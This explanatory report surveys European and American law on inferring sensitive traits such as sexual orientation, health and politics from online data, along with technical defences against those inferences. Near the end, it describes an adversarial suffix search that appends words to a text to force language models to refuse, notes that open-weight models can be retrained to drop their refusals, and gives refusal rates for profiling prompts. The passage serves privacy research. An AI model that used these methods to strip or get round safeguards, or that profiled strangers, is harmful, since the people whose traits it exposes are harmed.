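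The deduction in *OT* was close to certain, whereas predictions from social media are usually much weaker. In *Lindenapotheke* (C-21/23), decided in October 2024, the CJEU moved towards covering weaker inferences. The case concerned a German pharmacy that sold non-prescription medicines through Amazon. The court ruled that the orders were health data because the medicine was probably for the customer, even though the customer might have been buying for someone else.

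The Court has not set a minimum probability. In the invented example of Target's model, buying lotion raises the probability of pregnancy from 5% to 12%. If a shift of that size makes a purchase health data, almost every purchase is health data, and supermarkets would need explicit consent to keep a loyalty card record. If it doesn't, a company can collect many weak clues, use them to choose who sees an advertisement, and argue that none of them reveals anything. The rulings quite clearly apply to a company that writes "pregnant" next to a customer's name, but it is much less clear whether they apply to a click model with thousands of weights and no label.

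*Schrems v Meta* (C-446/21) concerned a system closer to that second kind. Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, had not stated his sexual orientation on Facebook, but he regularly received advertisements aimed at gay people, which Meta had based on an analysis of interests rather than a recorded orientation. He had also said at a public panel discussion that he was gay, and the Austrian courts asked whether that allowed Meta to use other data about his orientation.

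The CJEU held in October 2024 that even if Schrems had made his orientation public, this did not entitle Meta to collect related data from other websites and apps and use them for advertising. The Court also ruled that a platform may not use all the data it has for advertising without limits on time or type. It was not asked whether predicting an interest in gay events amounts to processing data about orientation. But these limits apply either way, and they may restrict inference more effectively than a dispute over how to classify the prediction, because a model with less of a person's history has fewer clues to combine.

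### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects. The exceptions are for contracts, specific laws and explicit consent. When the exception is for a contract or consent, the person can ask for a human to intervene and can contest the outcome. For years, companies that produced scores could easily say the rule didn't apply to them, because they only calculated a number and their clients made the decision.

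In *SCHUFA* (case C-634/21), decided in December 2023, the CJEU ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the client "draws strongly" on the score. SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, had given a bank a score for someone who was then refused a loan. When the applicant asked what data it held, SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the details as a trade secret. If calculating the score did not count as a decision, the bank would be responsible for a decision it could not explain, and SCHUFA, the only company that could explain it, would have no duty to do so.

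The same reasoning should apply to a service that scores job applicants on their social media profiles, if employers rely heavily on its scores. It would not help an applicant whose employer reads a dossier, forms an opinion and rejects them. The Court also left open how heavily a client must rely on a score, so companies can still argue that a human made the real decision.

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. In February 2025 the CJEU ruled that the customer was entitled to an explanation of how the assessment had used their data. Handing over a formula would not be enough, because few people could understand it. A company that claims a trade secret must show the material to a court or regulator, which decides how much the person may see.

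### The case for a right to reasonable inferences

In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), Wachter and Mittelstadt argued that the GDPR treats inferences as "economy class" personal data. On their reading, the CJEU had restricted data protection law to checking whether input data are lawful and correct, so people had some control over how a company collected their data but very little over how it evaluated those data.

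Two of the cases they discuss show why. In *YS* (2014), applicants for Dutch residence permits wanted to see the legal analysis in their files. The Court held that the facts about them were personal data but the analysis was not. In *Nowak* (2017), an Irish trainee accountant asked for his failed examination script. The Court accepted that his answers and the examiner's comments were his personal data, but noted that he could not use the right of correction to change a wrong answer. Someone who thinks an assessment is unfair has to rely on other laws, such as those on examinations or immigration.

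Wachter and Mittelstadt propose a new right against "high-risk" inferences. They mean inferences that damage privacy or reputation, and those that are hard to verify but guide important decisions. Before drawing such an inference, a company would have to explain

- why the data are an acceptable basis for it
- why the inference is relevant to, and acceptable for, the purpose
- whether the data and the method are accurate and statistically reliable.

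People could then challenge an inference they considered unreasonable.

The insurer Admiral's abandoned plan to judge young drivers by their Facebook posts shows how this might work. Admiral would have had to justify using posts about a night out to price car insurance, show that conscientiousness is linked to accidents, and publish evidence about its model. If the model put 40 of every 100 drivers on the wrong side of the median for conscientiousness, a regulator might accept it for setting a small discount but not for refusing insurance.

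Wachter and Mittelstadt acknowledge that the right would have to be balanced against trade secrets, intellectual property, freedom of expression and the freedom to run a business. An inference is in some ways an opinion, and people often form unreliable opinions about each other. The conflict with free expression would be sharper in the United States, where in 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the use of doctors' prescribing records for marketing.

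The third requirement, proving accuracy, would also give companies a reason to collect more sensitive data. To show that it can reliably infer depression, a company needs to know which people in its test group are depressed. The right is harder to apply when no one decides to infer a particular trait. For example, if an advertising model ends up selecting Muslims because they click on halal groceries, the company has no obvious inference to justify.

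The third requirement also does little for someone harmed by a correct inference. A man exposed to his family as gay gains nothing from proof that the model was reliable. He would have to rely on the first two requirements, which depend on what a court considers "acceptable", and reasonable judges will disagree about that. The proposal therefore seems strongest for hiring, credit and insurance, where accuracy matters to the person and a regulator can test it. *SCHUFA* and the Dun & Bradstreet ruling have since entitled people to some of the explanation that Wachter and Mittelstadt wanted in such cases, but only after the decision, and neither ruling requires the company to justify the inference beforehand.

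### Bans on particular uses

The EU has banned some uses of profiling outright rather than creating a general right. Since February 2024 the Digital Services Act has prohibited all but the smallest online platforms from showing advertisements based on profiling with special category data. Unlike the GDPR, the Act makes no exception for users who consent. It also bans showing profiling-based advertisements to users the platform is reasonably certain are minors, and requires the largest platforms to offer a feed not based on profiling. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover.

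The ban clearly covers an advertiser who selects users by a label such as "Homosexuality". It is less clear whether the ban covers a lookalike audience built from the customers of a diabetes shop. Because the Act uses the GDPR's definition, the CJEU's broad reading of Article 9 suggests that it should, but the Court has not ruled on this.

Political advertising has had its own regulation since October 2025. A campaign can use personal data to target people online only if it collected the data from them, they separately agreed to political targeting, and the targeting involves no profiling with special category data. Cambridge Analytica's method would have failed all three conditions, because it predicted the politics of app users' friends without asking them.

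Google announced in November 2024 that it would stop carrying political advertisements in the EU before the rules took effect, and Meta followed in July 2025, calling the requirements unworkable. Their withdrawal removes a legal route for targeting voters by predicted traits on the largest platforms, but it also removes advertisements that used no such predictions. A small party or charity that relied on cheap online advertising loses more than a party with a large following of its own. Ordinary posts remain, and recommendation systems still use profiles to rank them.

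The AI Act's prohibitions took effect in February 2025. The most relevant to attribute inference bans systems that use biometric data to sort individuals by race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. A company or government agency in the EU that used a model like Wang and Kosinski's on people's faces would violate this ban, regardless of how well the model worked. The Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research.

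But posts, Likes and lists of friends are not biometric data. An agency that inferred the same man's orientation from his posts would have to comply with the GDPR but would not violate this prohibition. This distinction is odd, because the evidence that Likes reveal orientation is about as strong as the evidence that faces do. The prohibition's list of attributes also omits health.

The Act also bans inferring emotions at work or in schools, except for medical or safety reasons, and predicting whether someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. It bans AI that causes significant harm by exploiting weaknesses due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. That might cover a casino's system for finding people prone to addiction, if a court accepted that addiction is a disability. The maximum fine for a prohibited practice is 7% of worldwide turnover.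 Lawmakers have since amended other parts of the Act. In July 2026, European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups, complained in *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break. Your rights are not* that the changes had weakened the Act before key safeguards fully applied.

### Where the Digital Omnibus stands

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes that includes amendments to the GDPR. As of early December 2026 those amendments are not law. The version national governments support would narrow the protection of inferred data in some ways, but much less than campaigners first feared.

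The biggest threat was a change in a leaked draft of the proposal that would have limited special category data to data that directly reveal a sensitive trait. This would have undone *OT* for most purposes. The published proposal dropped the change, as Brandstätter (2025) reported in *Simplifying of EU privacy rules leaves sensitive data definition untouched*.

The Commission proposed a narrower definition of personal data, under which information would not count as personal for a company that had no realistic means of identifying the person, even if another company could. An advertising firm that held only device identifiers might then have argued that the GDPR did not apply to its profiles. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that Wojciech Wiewiórowski, the EU's data protection supervisor, warned that this "would significantly narrow the concept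 of personal data".

The Council of the EU, which represents national governments, rejected the new definition when it agreed its position on 21 October 2026. It wants rules on pseudonymisation instead, with guidance from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the body of national regulators. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position.

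The Council does want to make it easier to train AI on personal data, including some sensitive data. An earlier draft from May, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), would apply the exception for sensitive data only if a company did not need the data and had tried to keep them out. The company would have to erase any it found or, if that was impossible or took disproportionate effort, stop the system from using them to produce outputs. The exception would not cover sensitive data that users type into a chatbot, or any system whose purpose requires such data.

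Under that draft, a company that wanted to build a detector of sexual orientation could not use the exception. The exception would help developers of general-purpose language models, which learn from huge collections of text that inevitably mention people's health and religion. These models can then profile strangers, although nobody built them to. EDRi (2026) argues that the exception weakens protection for both explicit and inferred sensitive data. *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), a post on the blog Truth on the Market, supports the exception and criticises governments for dropping a proposal that would have given a body other than the EDPB authority over what counts as personal data.

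EDRi's fear seems partly justified. The draft would remove an obstacle to building models that can make sensitive inferences, and enforcing rules against thousands of users is harder than against a few developers. But anyone who asks a model for a sensitive inference about a particular person would still need a legal ground.

The European Parliament has yet to agree its own position, and the two sides must then negotiate. Rudl expected this in February 2027. That date may slip. *Digital Omnibus*, a December news item from the Swedish employers' federation Svenskt Näringsliv, reports that Parliament has paused its talks because its largest group, the European People's Party, is split.

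### California's rules

The California Consumer Privacy Act, in force since 2020, is the best-known American law on inferences. It treats an inference as personal information if a business draws it from other personal information to create a profile of someone's preferences, psychological trends, behaviour, attitudes, intelligence or abilities.

The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, concluded in a March 2022 opinion that this covers inferences a business makes for its own use. A person who asks what a business knows about them is entitled to these inferences too, even if the business drew them from public records that the law does not protect. The business can keep its algorithm secret but generally has to disclose the inferences. An attorney general's opinion does not bind courts, though they usually give it weight.

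Californians who can see an inference about themselves can't necessarily have it deleted. The right to deletion covers information that a business collected from the person, and the business made the inference itself. Californians can also tell a business to limit its use of sensitive information, but only if the business uses it to infer characteristics. In *Meta v Bundeskartellamt*, by contrast, the CJEU held that the company's aim was irrelevant. A click model that unintentionally sorts users by religion is therefore easier to defend in California than in Europe.

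Businesses must comply with California's newer rules on automated decisions from January 2027. A business that uses software to fully or largely replace human judgment in decisions about lending, housing, education, jobs or healthcare will have to notify people beforehand, explain the logic on request and, with some exceptions, let them opt out. The rules exclude advertising, so they would cover a program that rejects job applicants because of their predicted personality, but not the system that decides who sees the job advertisement.

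Washington State's My Health My Data Act goes further for health. It protects information that a business derives from non-health data, including through machine learning, if the business uses it to link a person to a health condition. The state attorney general's guidance gives a retailer's "pregnancy prediction score" as an example. Using Target's method, described in Duhigg's article, therefore requires consent in at least one state.

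### Federal law and the FTC

Congress considered general privacy bills in 2022 and 2024, but neither became law. Existing federal privacy statutes cover particular sectors. The main health privacy law applies to doctors, hospitals and insurers, so it protects a diagnosis of depression in a medical record but not the same diagnosis inferred by a social network.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act is more useful, because it covers reports that companies sell for decisions about credit, insurance or employment, whatever data they come from. It lets people see these reports and dispute errors. In 2012 the data broker Spokeo paid $800,000 to settle FTC allegations that it had sold recruiters profiles, compiled partly from social networks, without following this law. But the law doesn't cover an employer who looks up applicants without buying a report. It also doesn't cover one who asks a chatbot, unless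 the chatbot's maker counts as a reporting agency.

For everything else, the FTC relies on its general power to stop unfair or deceptive practices. Deception is easier to prove because it requires only a misleading claim, such as Cambridge Analytica's promise not to collect identifiable information. The FTC's 2019 order required the company to delete the data and any algorithms derived from them. Deleting the algorithms matters for inference because a trained model still works after its training data are gone.

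The FTC has also treated selling inferences as unfair in itself. In December 2024 it accused the data broker Gravy Analytics of using phone location data to infer people's medical decisions, political activities and religious views, and of selling those inferences. The settlement restricted this business but included no fine, because the FTC generally can't impose one for a first offence of this kind. The FTC's approach also depends on who runs it, whereas a statute would bind every administration.

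### Whether the penalties reach inferences

Regulators have imposed large penalties on companies that profile people, though rarely for the inference itself.

| Year | Company and authority | Penalty | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Facebook, FTC | $5 billion | Breaking an earlier privacy order |
| 2021 | WhatsApp, Ireland | €225 million | Telling users and non-users too little about its use of data |
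| 2021 | Grindr, Norway | NOK 65 million | Sharing users' data without valid consent |
| 2023 | Meta, Ireland | €390 million | Personalised advertising without a valid legal ground |
| 2024 | LinkedIn, Ireland | €310 million | Analysing behaviour for advertising without a valid legal ground |
| 2025 | Healthline, California | $1.55 million | Privacy breaches including sharing article titles that suggested a diagnosis |
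| 2026 | Xandr, Norway | NOK 92 million | Using Grindr users' data without valid consent |

The WhatsApp case is one of the few involving people without accounts, whose numbers the company got from users' address books. The LinkedIn case comes closest to penalising inference, but the regulator objected to the lack of a legal ground, and LinkedIn could in principle have analysed the same behaviour with valid consent.

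Norway's data protection regulator applied Article 9 to the simplest kind of inference when it fined Xandr, an advertising company owned by Microsoft. According to the EDPB's *Norwegian DPA fines Xandr EUR 8 600 000 for unlawful processing*, when companies bid to show a Grindr user an advertisement, Xandr received the person's advertising identifier and IP address, along with the fact that they were using Grindr. The regulator ruled that this fact is in itself data about sexual orientation. Xandr had relied on Grindr to obtain consent, and the regulator held that Xandr should have checked whether the consent was valid.

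The decision came more than six years after the Norwegian Consumer Council complained in 2020. *Xandr deleted Grindr records mid-probe, Norway's NOK 92m decision shows* (Rijo, 2026) also reports that the maximum fine was €20 million because the regulator used Xandr's turnover. Four per cent of Microsoft's turnover would have been several billion euros. *Norway fined a Microsoft subsidiary $9.6 million* (Chen, 2026) reports that Xandr had three weeks to appeal.

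The Austrian postal service provides a clearer case of statistical inference. It used characteristics such as age and address to estimate which political parties people favoured, and sold addresses for political advertising. It held predicted party affinities for about 2.2 million people. Austria's regulator fined the company €18 million in 2019, which led to years of litigation. One man, upset that the company had linked him to a party he disliked, sued for €1,000. In his case, the CJEU ruled in 2023 that a breach of the GDPR does not by itself entitle someone to compensation. Claimants must also prove that they suffered harm. The harm does not have to reach any minimum level of seriousness, but it is difficult to prove when the inference has stayed in a database.

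### What companies changed

Platforms have restricted some ad targeting based on sensitive traits. In January 2022, Meta removed options to target ads by interests related to health, sexual orientation, religion and politics. In June 2024, LinkedIn stopped letting European advertisers target users by the groups they had joined, after campaigners complained under the Digital Services Act that membership could reveal sensitive traits. Both changes make it harder for advertisers to target a sensitive group by name, but they can still use proxies to reach it.

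Meta's core business in Europe has also survived. The Irish fine of €390 million was little more than one day of Meta's revenue. After that fine and the CJEU's ruling, Meta offered users a choice in November 2023 between accepting personalised advertising and paying a monthly fee. The European Commission fined it €200 million for this in April 2025 under a separate law on the largest platforms. Meta then agreed to offer a free version with less personalised advertising from January 2026. Users have gained an option, but Meta profiles anyone who accepts the original terms much as before.

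### What people get when they ask

Companies often respond to access requests with records of a person's activity but few of their inferences about that person, even though a request should be the simplest way to discover them. Of the nine companies the FTC examined, only one included its advertising categories in the data that users could download. That finding predates California's 2022 opinion, and there is little public evidence of how much the opinion has improved disclosure of inferences.

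People who go to court get more information. Drivers for Uber and Ola, another ride-hailing company, used the GDPR to demand information about how the companies assessed them. In April 2023 an Amsterdam appeals court ordered the companies to disclose more, including Ola's fraud probability scores. In late 2025, after more than a decade of litigation, Austria's Supreme Court granted Schrems full access to his Facebook data. Few people would go to court to find out whether a platform has inferred that they are gay.

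Sometimes a company also has nothing on file to disclose. A platform may calculate the probability that someone will click on an advertisement, use it for a fraction of a second and discard it. Users would learn nothing from seeing the vectors that represent them. The right of access works best when companies store labels, so a company that replaces its labels with continuous predictions has less to disclose, even though it infers as much as before.

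The Digital Omnibus could make such requests harder. The Commission proposed letting companies refuse a request, or charge for it, if the person is abusing the right for purposes other than protecting their data. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, Europe's data protection authorities responded that refusal should depend on abusive intention. The difference matters to workers, because a driver who asks for a fraud score to challenge a dismissal has a purpose beyond data protection but is hardly abusing the right. *Digitaler Omnibus* (Turki, 2026) describes a study by the European Trade Union Institute, which concludes that the proposal would weaken workers' data protection rights.

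## Technical protections and how well they work

Technical protections are meant to stop predictions from working, usually by changing the data a model receives, whereas a legal right to see or contest an inference helps only after a company has made one.

### Hiding Likes from the model

In *Enhancing Transparency and Control when Drawing Data-Driven Inferences about Individuals*, Chen, Fraiberger and colleagues (2015) proposed a "cloaking device" that would let people hide chosen Likes from a platform's predictions while keeping them visible to friends. The tool would show users which Likes had caused an inference, so they could hide only those.

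Suppose a platform scores users by adding up the weights of the pages they like, and targets the 10% with the highest scores. The tool hides a user's Likes one at a time, starting with the largest weight, until the score falls below the cut-off for the top 10%. If someone's four Likes have weights of 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, their score is 2.0. With a cut-off of 1.2, hiding the first Like is enough, because it lowers the score to 1.1.

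Chen and colleagues (2016) reported results for 23 inferences in a shorter paper with the same title. They used data from 164,883 American myPersonality users and the method from the 2013 study of Likes. On average, a user in the top 10% had to hide seven or eight Likes, about 2 to 3% of their total.

| Inference | Likes to hide, all flagged users | Correctly flagged users only | All flagged users, with a naive Bayes model |
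|---|---|---|---|
| Gay (men) | 5.7 | 10.9 | 17.8 |
| Democrat | 8.5 | 8.5 | 65.4 |
| Female | 10.0 | 10.0 | 320.7 |
| Muslim | 11.7 | 27.8 | 31.1 |
| Uses drugs | 12.2 | 12.1 | 20.5 |
| Average of all 23 | 7.5 | 9.9 | 50.6 |

Users who had the trait usually had to hide more Likes, because more of their Likes reflected it. A Muslim user had to hide about 28, while a user the model had wrongly flagged as Muslim had to hide about three.

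The last column shows what happens if the platform switches to naive Bayes, a simple model that treats every Like as independent evidence. Someone who likes ten pages about one band has revealed little more than someone who likes one of them. Logistic regression accounts for this overlap, but naive Bayes counts all ten Likes in full, so the user has to hide far more Likes to lower the score. Naive Bayes was only slightly less accurate, so a platform could defeat cloaking by switching to it.

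Falling below the cut-off also hides a man only partly. With an AUC of 0.88 and the bell-shaped scores assumed earlier, a man just outside the top 10% would still look about two and a half times as likely to be gay as the average man. Telling a man which of his Likes make him look gay also requires the platform to run a model that predicts who is gay, which it might not otherwise have built.

### How cloaking wears off

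People keep adding Likes after cloaking their old ones. Goethals, Matz and colleagues (2023) simulated this with myPersonality data in *The Impact of Cloaking Digital Footprints on User Privacy and Personalization*. They removed a random half of each user's Likes, applied cloaking to the users a model then placed in its top 5%, and gradually restored the missing Likes as if they were new. Among users flagged as men, the cloaking still worked for 57.6% once their Likes had grown by 10%, but for only 21.5% once their Likes had doubled.

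Hiding whole topics protected users for much longer. A program sorted the pages into 50 topics according to who liked them. If a user had to hide one page, the tool also hid every other page on the same topic, including any that the user liked later. This still worked for 86.6% of the flagged men after their Likes had doubled.

One user in the paper, called John, had to hide only his Likes for "Conservative" and "Chick-fil-A" for the model to stop classifying him as a Republican. When restored Likes doubled his total to 175, the model classified him as a Republican again. Hiding the topics of right-wing politics and Christianity prevented this and left 149 Likes available for personalisation. In most cases, hiding topics reduced the accuracy of personality predictions only slightly, so users could keep much of the personalisation they wanted. However, the restored Likes came from the same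 period as the others, so the simulation doesn't account for changes in people's tastes.

Refitting the model could weaken cloaking further. Suppose nearly everyone who likes page A also likes page B. A model may put all the weight on A, because B adds nothing. If many people hide A and the platform refits the model to the remaining Likes, the weight will shift to B, and hiding A will no longer help. Chen and colleagues assumed a fixed model, so they did not examine this effect. Goethals and colleagues write of a system that "relearns", but do not make clear whether they refitted the model as new Likes arrived. The loss of protection they measured is therefore good evidence of the effect of new Likes, but the further effect of retraining is unknown.

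### Adding misleading traces

Instead of hiding real data, users can add false data. BlurMe, which Udi Weinsberg and colleagues published in 2012, adds film ratings to a person's profile to conceal their gender from a recommendation service. It chooses films more typical of the other gender, so each added rating pushes the prediction the wrong way. The researchers found that this could mislead gender classifiers with almost no effect on the recommendations. But in 2019 Christopher Strucks and colleagues showed that simple graphs of the ratings could reveal that someone had used BlurMe, and which films it had added. A company that identifies the added films can ignore them when predicting gender.

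AttriGuard, which Jinyuan Jia and Neil Gong published in 2018, sets a limit on the average number of changes to a user's profile. For each possible value of an attribute, it finds the smallest change that would make a model predict that value. It then picks a value at random, using probabilities that keep the average within the limit, and makes the corresponding change.

Suppose a user lives in Boston and a model correctly predicts this from their app ratings. Three extra ratings would make it predict Chicago, and six would make it predict Denver. If the user accepts three extra ratings on average, AttriGuard can make the model predict each city a third of the time, since (0 + 3 + 6) / 3 = 3, and the prediction then reveals nothing about where the user lives. If the user accepts only 1.5 on average, AttriGuard could leave the profile unchanged half the time and pick one of the three cities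 at random otherwise. The model would then be right two thirds of the time.

Jia and Gong tested AttriGuard on people's ratings of Android apps, from which a model could infer their city. Changing no more than about four ratings per user on average cut the accuracy of several models by roughly three quarters, including some adapted to the defence. Users don't know which model someone else will apply to them, so AttriGuard's changes are computed using a model of its own. The defence therefore works only to the extent that different models make similar mistakes.

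In *Hiding opinions from machine learning*, Waniek, Magdy and Rahwan (2022) tested whether Twitter users could hide their opinions on subjects such as feminism or abortion by adding or dropping accounts they follow or mention. They used one model to choose the changes, then tried to detect the opinion with that model and three others. Dropping revealing accounts had a negligible effect on three of the four models, because plenty of other evidence remained. Adding accounts typical of the opposite opinion made three of the four perform worse than random guessing. The exception was a neural network that had been the least accurate before the changes. All four models were trained on unaltered profiles, so the experiment doesn't show how well they would perform if their training data included profiles with accounts added this way.

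People would need software to choose the decoys. Waniek and colleagues showed 1,143 American Twitter users words and accounts that a model strongly associated with being for or against feminism, Hillary Clinton or atheism. The participants identified the correct side only 33% of the time for feminism, 39% for Clinton and 50% for atheism.

The more serious drawback is that decoys make the user appear to hold the opposite opinion, rather than none. A student who follows accounts to mislead a model may also mislead a visa officer who reads the profile, and some decoys could do more harm than revealing the opinion they conceal. Decoys and cloaking also can't stop a platform from inferring attributes from the user's friends.

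### Differential privacy and population patterns

Differential privacy protects the people whose records go into an analysis. It requires random noise in the result, enough to satisfy

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S)

Here M is the analysis, D is a set of records, D′ is the same set with one person's record removed, and S is any group of possible results. The condition must also hold with D and D′ swapped. The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the guarantee. If ε is 0.1, then e^ε is about 1.11, so including someone's record can make any given result at most 11% more likely.

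Suppose 10,000 men who like a certain page have stated their orientation, and 3,000 of them are gay. A standard way to publish the number of gay men with an ε of 0.1 is to add random noise that averages about 10 in either direction and stays below 30 about 95% of the time. Nobody can tell with any confidence from the result whether a particular man was in the data, but the published share will be very close to 30%.

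Take a man who likes the page but has never stated his orientation. The count did not include his record, so the analysis could not leak it. But anyone who sees the result can raise their estimate that he is gay from about 4%, the base rate among men in the study of Likes, to 30%. Differential privacy guarantees that the result would be nearly the same without any one person's data, so someone who withholds their data to avoid being profiled barely changes what others can infer from it. This is a precise version of Barocas and Nissenbaum's complaint that withholding data makes no difference.

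The technique works well for its intended purpose. *Social capital I*, a study of friendships and economic mobility, calculated statistics about communities from Facebook data, then added noise to those statistics using methods from this field. Readers can learn how communities differ without learning about any one user.

Adding noise to a person's record before the platform sees it would limit predictions about that person, but it would also make the record much less useful. The median user in the 2013 study had 68 Likes among 55,814 pages. If a phone flipped each entry with a probability of 1%, it would add about 557 false Likes, and only about one in nine recorded Likes would be real. This would make it harder to predict the person's religion, but also harder to predict which videos they would enjoy.

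### Attack or imputation

Computer scientists disagree about whether predicting a person's attributes from population patterns is a privacy attack. In research on machine learning security, "attribute inference" often refers more narrowly to an attack in which someone who knows part of a record from a model's training data uses the model to fill in the rest. In a 2022 paper, Bargav Jayaraman and David Evans asked whether such attacks are just imputation, the statistical practice of filling in missing values from patterns in other data.

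"Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?" compares attacks on trained models with guesses by someone who has no access to the model but knows as much about the population. Earlier attacks revealed no more than those guesses did. A new attack, which examined the model's internal workings, identified some people with a sensitive attribute whom the guesses would have missed. Training the model with differential privacy didn't prevent this. That makes sense if the attack recovered a pattern in the training data rather than one person's record, because differential privacy limits only what the model reveals about any one record.

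Hartmann, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, describe a way to tell whether an attack relies on information the model memorised about a person or on what it learned about similar people. The tester removes the person's record, retrains the model and repeats the attack. If the attack now fails, it probably relied on memorisation, whereas if it still succeeds, it relied on general patterns.

By this test, all the predictions from Likes were imputation, because Kosinski and colleagues scored each user with a model fitted to other people. Engineers need the distinction to know whether a change in training would help, but it matters much less to the people whose traits a model predicts. A company could truthfully advertise a predictor of sexual orientation as differentially private, but protecting the people it is used on would still require limits on its inputs or its use.

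### Rewriting text before posting

One way to protect a post is to remove names, places and dates. Staab and colleagues tested this on their dataset of Reddit comments, using a commercial Microsoft Azure tool that replaced any place, person, organisation, date or number it recognised with an asterisk. GPT-4 still inferred location with 55% accuracy, down from about 86%. The tool isn't designed to remove phrases such as "hook turn", which can reveal a location without naming it.

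The tool helped most where people had stated the fact more or less openly. At the easiest of the five difficulty levels, inference accuracy fell from 85% to 44%. At the third level, where a reader has to reason from clues, it fell only from 78% to 64%.

A language model can find clues that such tools miss. In adversarial anonymisation, published by Staab's group in 2025, one model tries to infer facts about the writer and explains its reasoning. Another then rewrites the text to remove the clues the first one used, and the two steps repeat. The rewriting can also remove what the writer wanted to say.

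*You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents IntentAnony, a system that tries to avoid this by first working out what the post is for. Someone asking for a dentist in Melbourne has to mention the city, but not that they watched the moon landing in first grade. The system keeps the clues that serve the post's purpose and blurs or removes the others. Shen and colleagues compared it with earlier methods on two collections of Reddit-style comments.

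| Method | PersonalReddit: facts still inferred | PersonalReddit: meaning lost | SynthPAI: facts still inferred | SynthPAI: meaning lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 65% | 0% | 61% | 0% |
| Dipper (plain paraphrasing) | 61% | 6% | 58% | 15% |
| Azure | 41% | 21% | 50% | 27% |
| RUPTA (language model) | 42% | 17% | 47% | 8% |
| Adversarial anonymisation | 37% | 17% | 33% | 15% |
| IntentAnony | 35% | 4% | 41% | 2% |

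The losses of meaning were measured with an automatic score. Paraphrasing alone gives almost no protection, because it rewords the text without removing the clues. IntentAnony preserved meaning best, but on SynthPAI it left more facts exposed than adversarial anonymisation. The paper's combined score ranks IntentAnony first on both collections, but two thirds of its usefulness component measures how many of the original words survive, which favours a method that changes little.

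None of the methods worked equally well for every attribute. On PersonalReddit, IntentAnony cut accuracy on location from 59% to 10%, but on gender only from 89% to 73%, and it gave no protection for income. Gender and income have few options, so an attacker can often guess them from weak clues. Azure also cut accuracy on location to 10% in this comparison, far below the 55% in the 2023 test. Results depend on the texts and the attacking model, so a figure from one test may not hold in another.

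Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs*, used an openly available model to find the words that mattered most to an inference, then prompted a second model to target those words when rewriting the text. GPT-4o's accuracy at inferring attributes from invented comments fell from 71% to 28%, compared with 39% after adversarial anonymisation, an older method. GPT-3.5 did the rewriting in both cases. When GPT-4o did it instead, the older method did slightly better (26% against 27%), so the choice of rewriter may matter as much as the method. The paper also scored the quality of the rewritten texts, but its tables conflict on which model produced them, so it is hard to say how much meaning the protection removed.

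Yan and colleagues also tried leaving the text unchanged and appending a string of words that makes a model refuse to answer. A program finds the string by trial and error, replacing a few words at a time and keeping changes that make a refusal more likely. This cut the accuracy of four open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, from around 50% to below 7%. If the attacker guesses at random after each refusal, accuracy is between 13% and 18%. The search requires access to a model's internal probabilities, so the researchers didn't apply it to GPT-4o or Gemini. The protection also fails if someone notices the odd ending and deletes it.

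Rewriting protects only what people have yet to post, and a user who sends drafts to a company's model for rewriting also gives that company the original text. Deleting old posts offers limited protection. In a small test in *GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026), 73% of correct inferences remained after the few posts behind them were removed.

### Refusal by model providers

Companies that run language models could train them to refuse requests to profile people. In Staab and colleagues' 2023 test, Meta's and OpenAI's models refused none of the requests, Anthropic's refused 2.8% and Google's 10.7%. Many of Google's refusals concerned comments on sensitive subjects such as domestic violence, so another safety filter may have caused them.

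Later models also seem to answer most such requests. Yan and colleagues write that the prompts don't trigger refusals. GPT-4o was right about 71% of the facts in the unprotected comments and Gemini 2.5 Pro about 68%, so they must have answered at least that often. OpenAI told TechCrunch in April 2025 that it had trained its models to refuse requests for private or sensitive information. These results are only weak evidence about how current models behave, because GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro are no longer the newest.

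A strict rule against models inferring personal attributes from text would block some legitimate uses. A novelist may ask where a passage seems to be set, and a user may paste in their own posts to see what they reveal. Adversarial anonymisation also needs a model to infer attributes from a text before it can remove the clues. A provider might do better to look for patterns of use, such as one customer submitting thousands of strangers' profiles.

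Neither approach protects against the use of open-weight models. People can run these on their own computers, where no provider sees the requests, and can retrain them to stop refusing. Meta's open-weight models were already right more than half the time in the 2023 test. Refusals by commercial services can therefore stop a curious acquaintance who has only a chatbot, but are unlikely to stop an organisation with some technical skill.

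### What platforms closed off

According to *Performing Platform Governance*, Facebook saw the problem after the Cambridge Analytica scandal as users having too little transparency and control over "bad actors" obtaining their information. That view suggests keeping outsiders away from the data, which does not stop the platform from making its own predictions. In 2018 Facebook sharply reduced what apps and researchers could collect through its data interfaces. Twitter ended free access for researchers in 2023 and, under its new name, X, made users' likes private in June 2024.

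These changes make it harder to build another myPersonality, but they don't remove the copies people already have. Staab and colleagues took the comments they studied from Pushshift, an archive of Reddit. Reddit cut off the archive's access in 2023, but anyone could still download a version of the old data. Closing an interface also doesn't protect a page that anyone can open in a browser.

Few measures reduce what the platform itself receives. One is Apple's requirement, introduced in iOS 14.5, that apps ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. Ullah, Boreli and Kanhere (2022), in *Privacy in targeted advertising on mobile devices*, write that this led to a "very public feud" with Facebook. They also report that Google planned to drop third-party cookies, which let advertisers follow people between websites, from its Chrome browser by 2022. Google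 later abandoned the plan.

When Meta removed its sensitive targeting options, it dropped "Hispanic Culture" but kept "Spanish Language", according to reporting by the nonprofit news site The Markup that Goethals and colleagues cite. Climate activists and medical researchers complained that they could no longer reach the people they wanted to.

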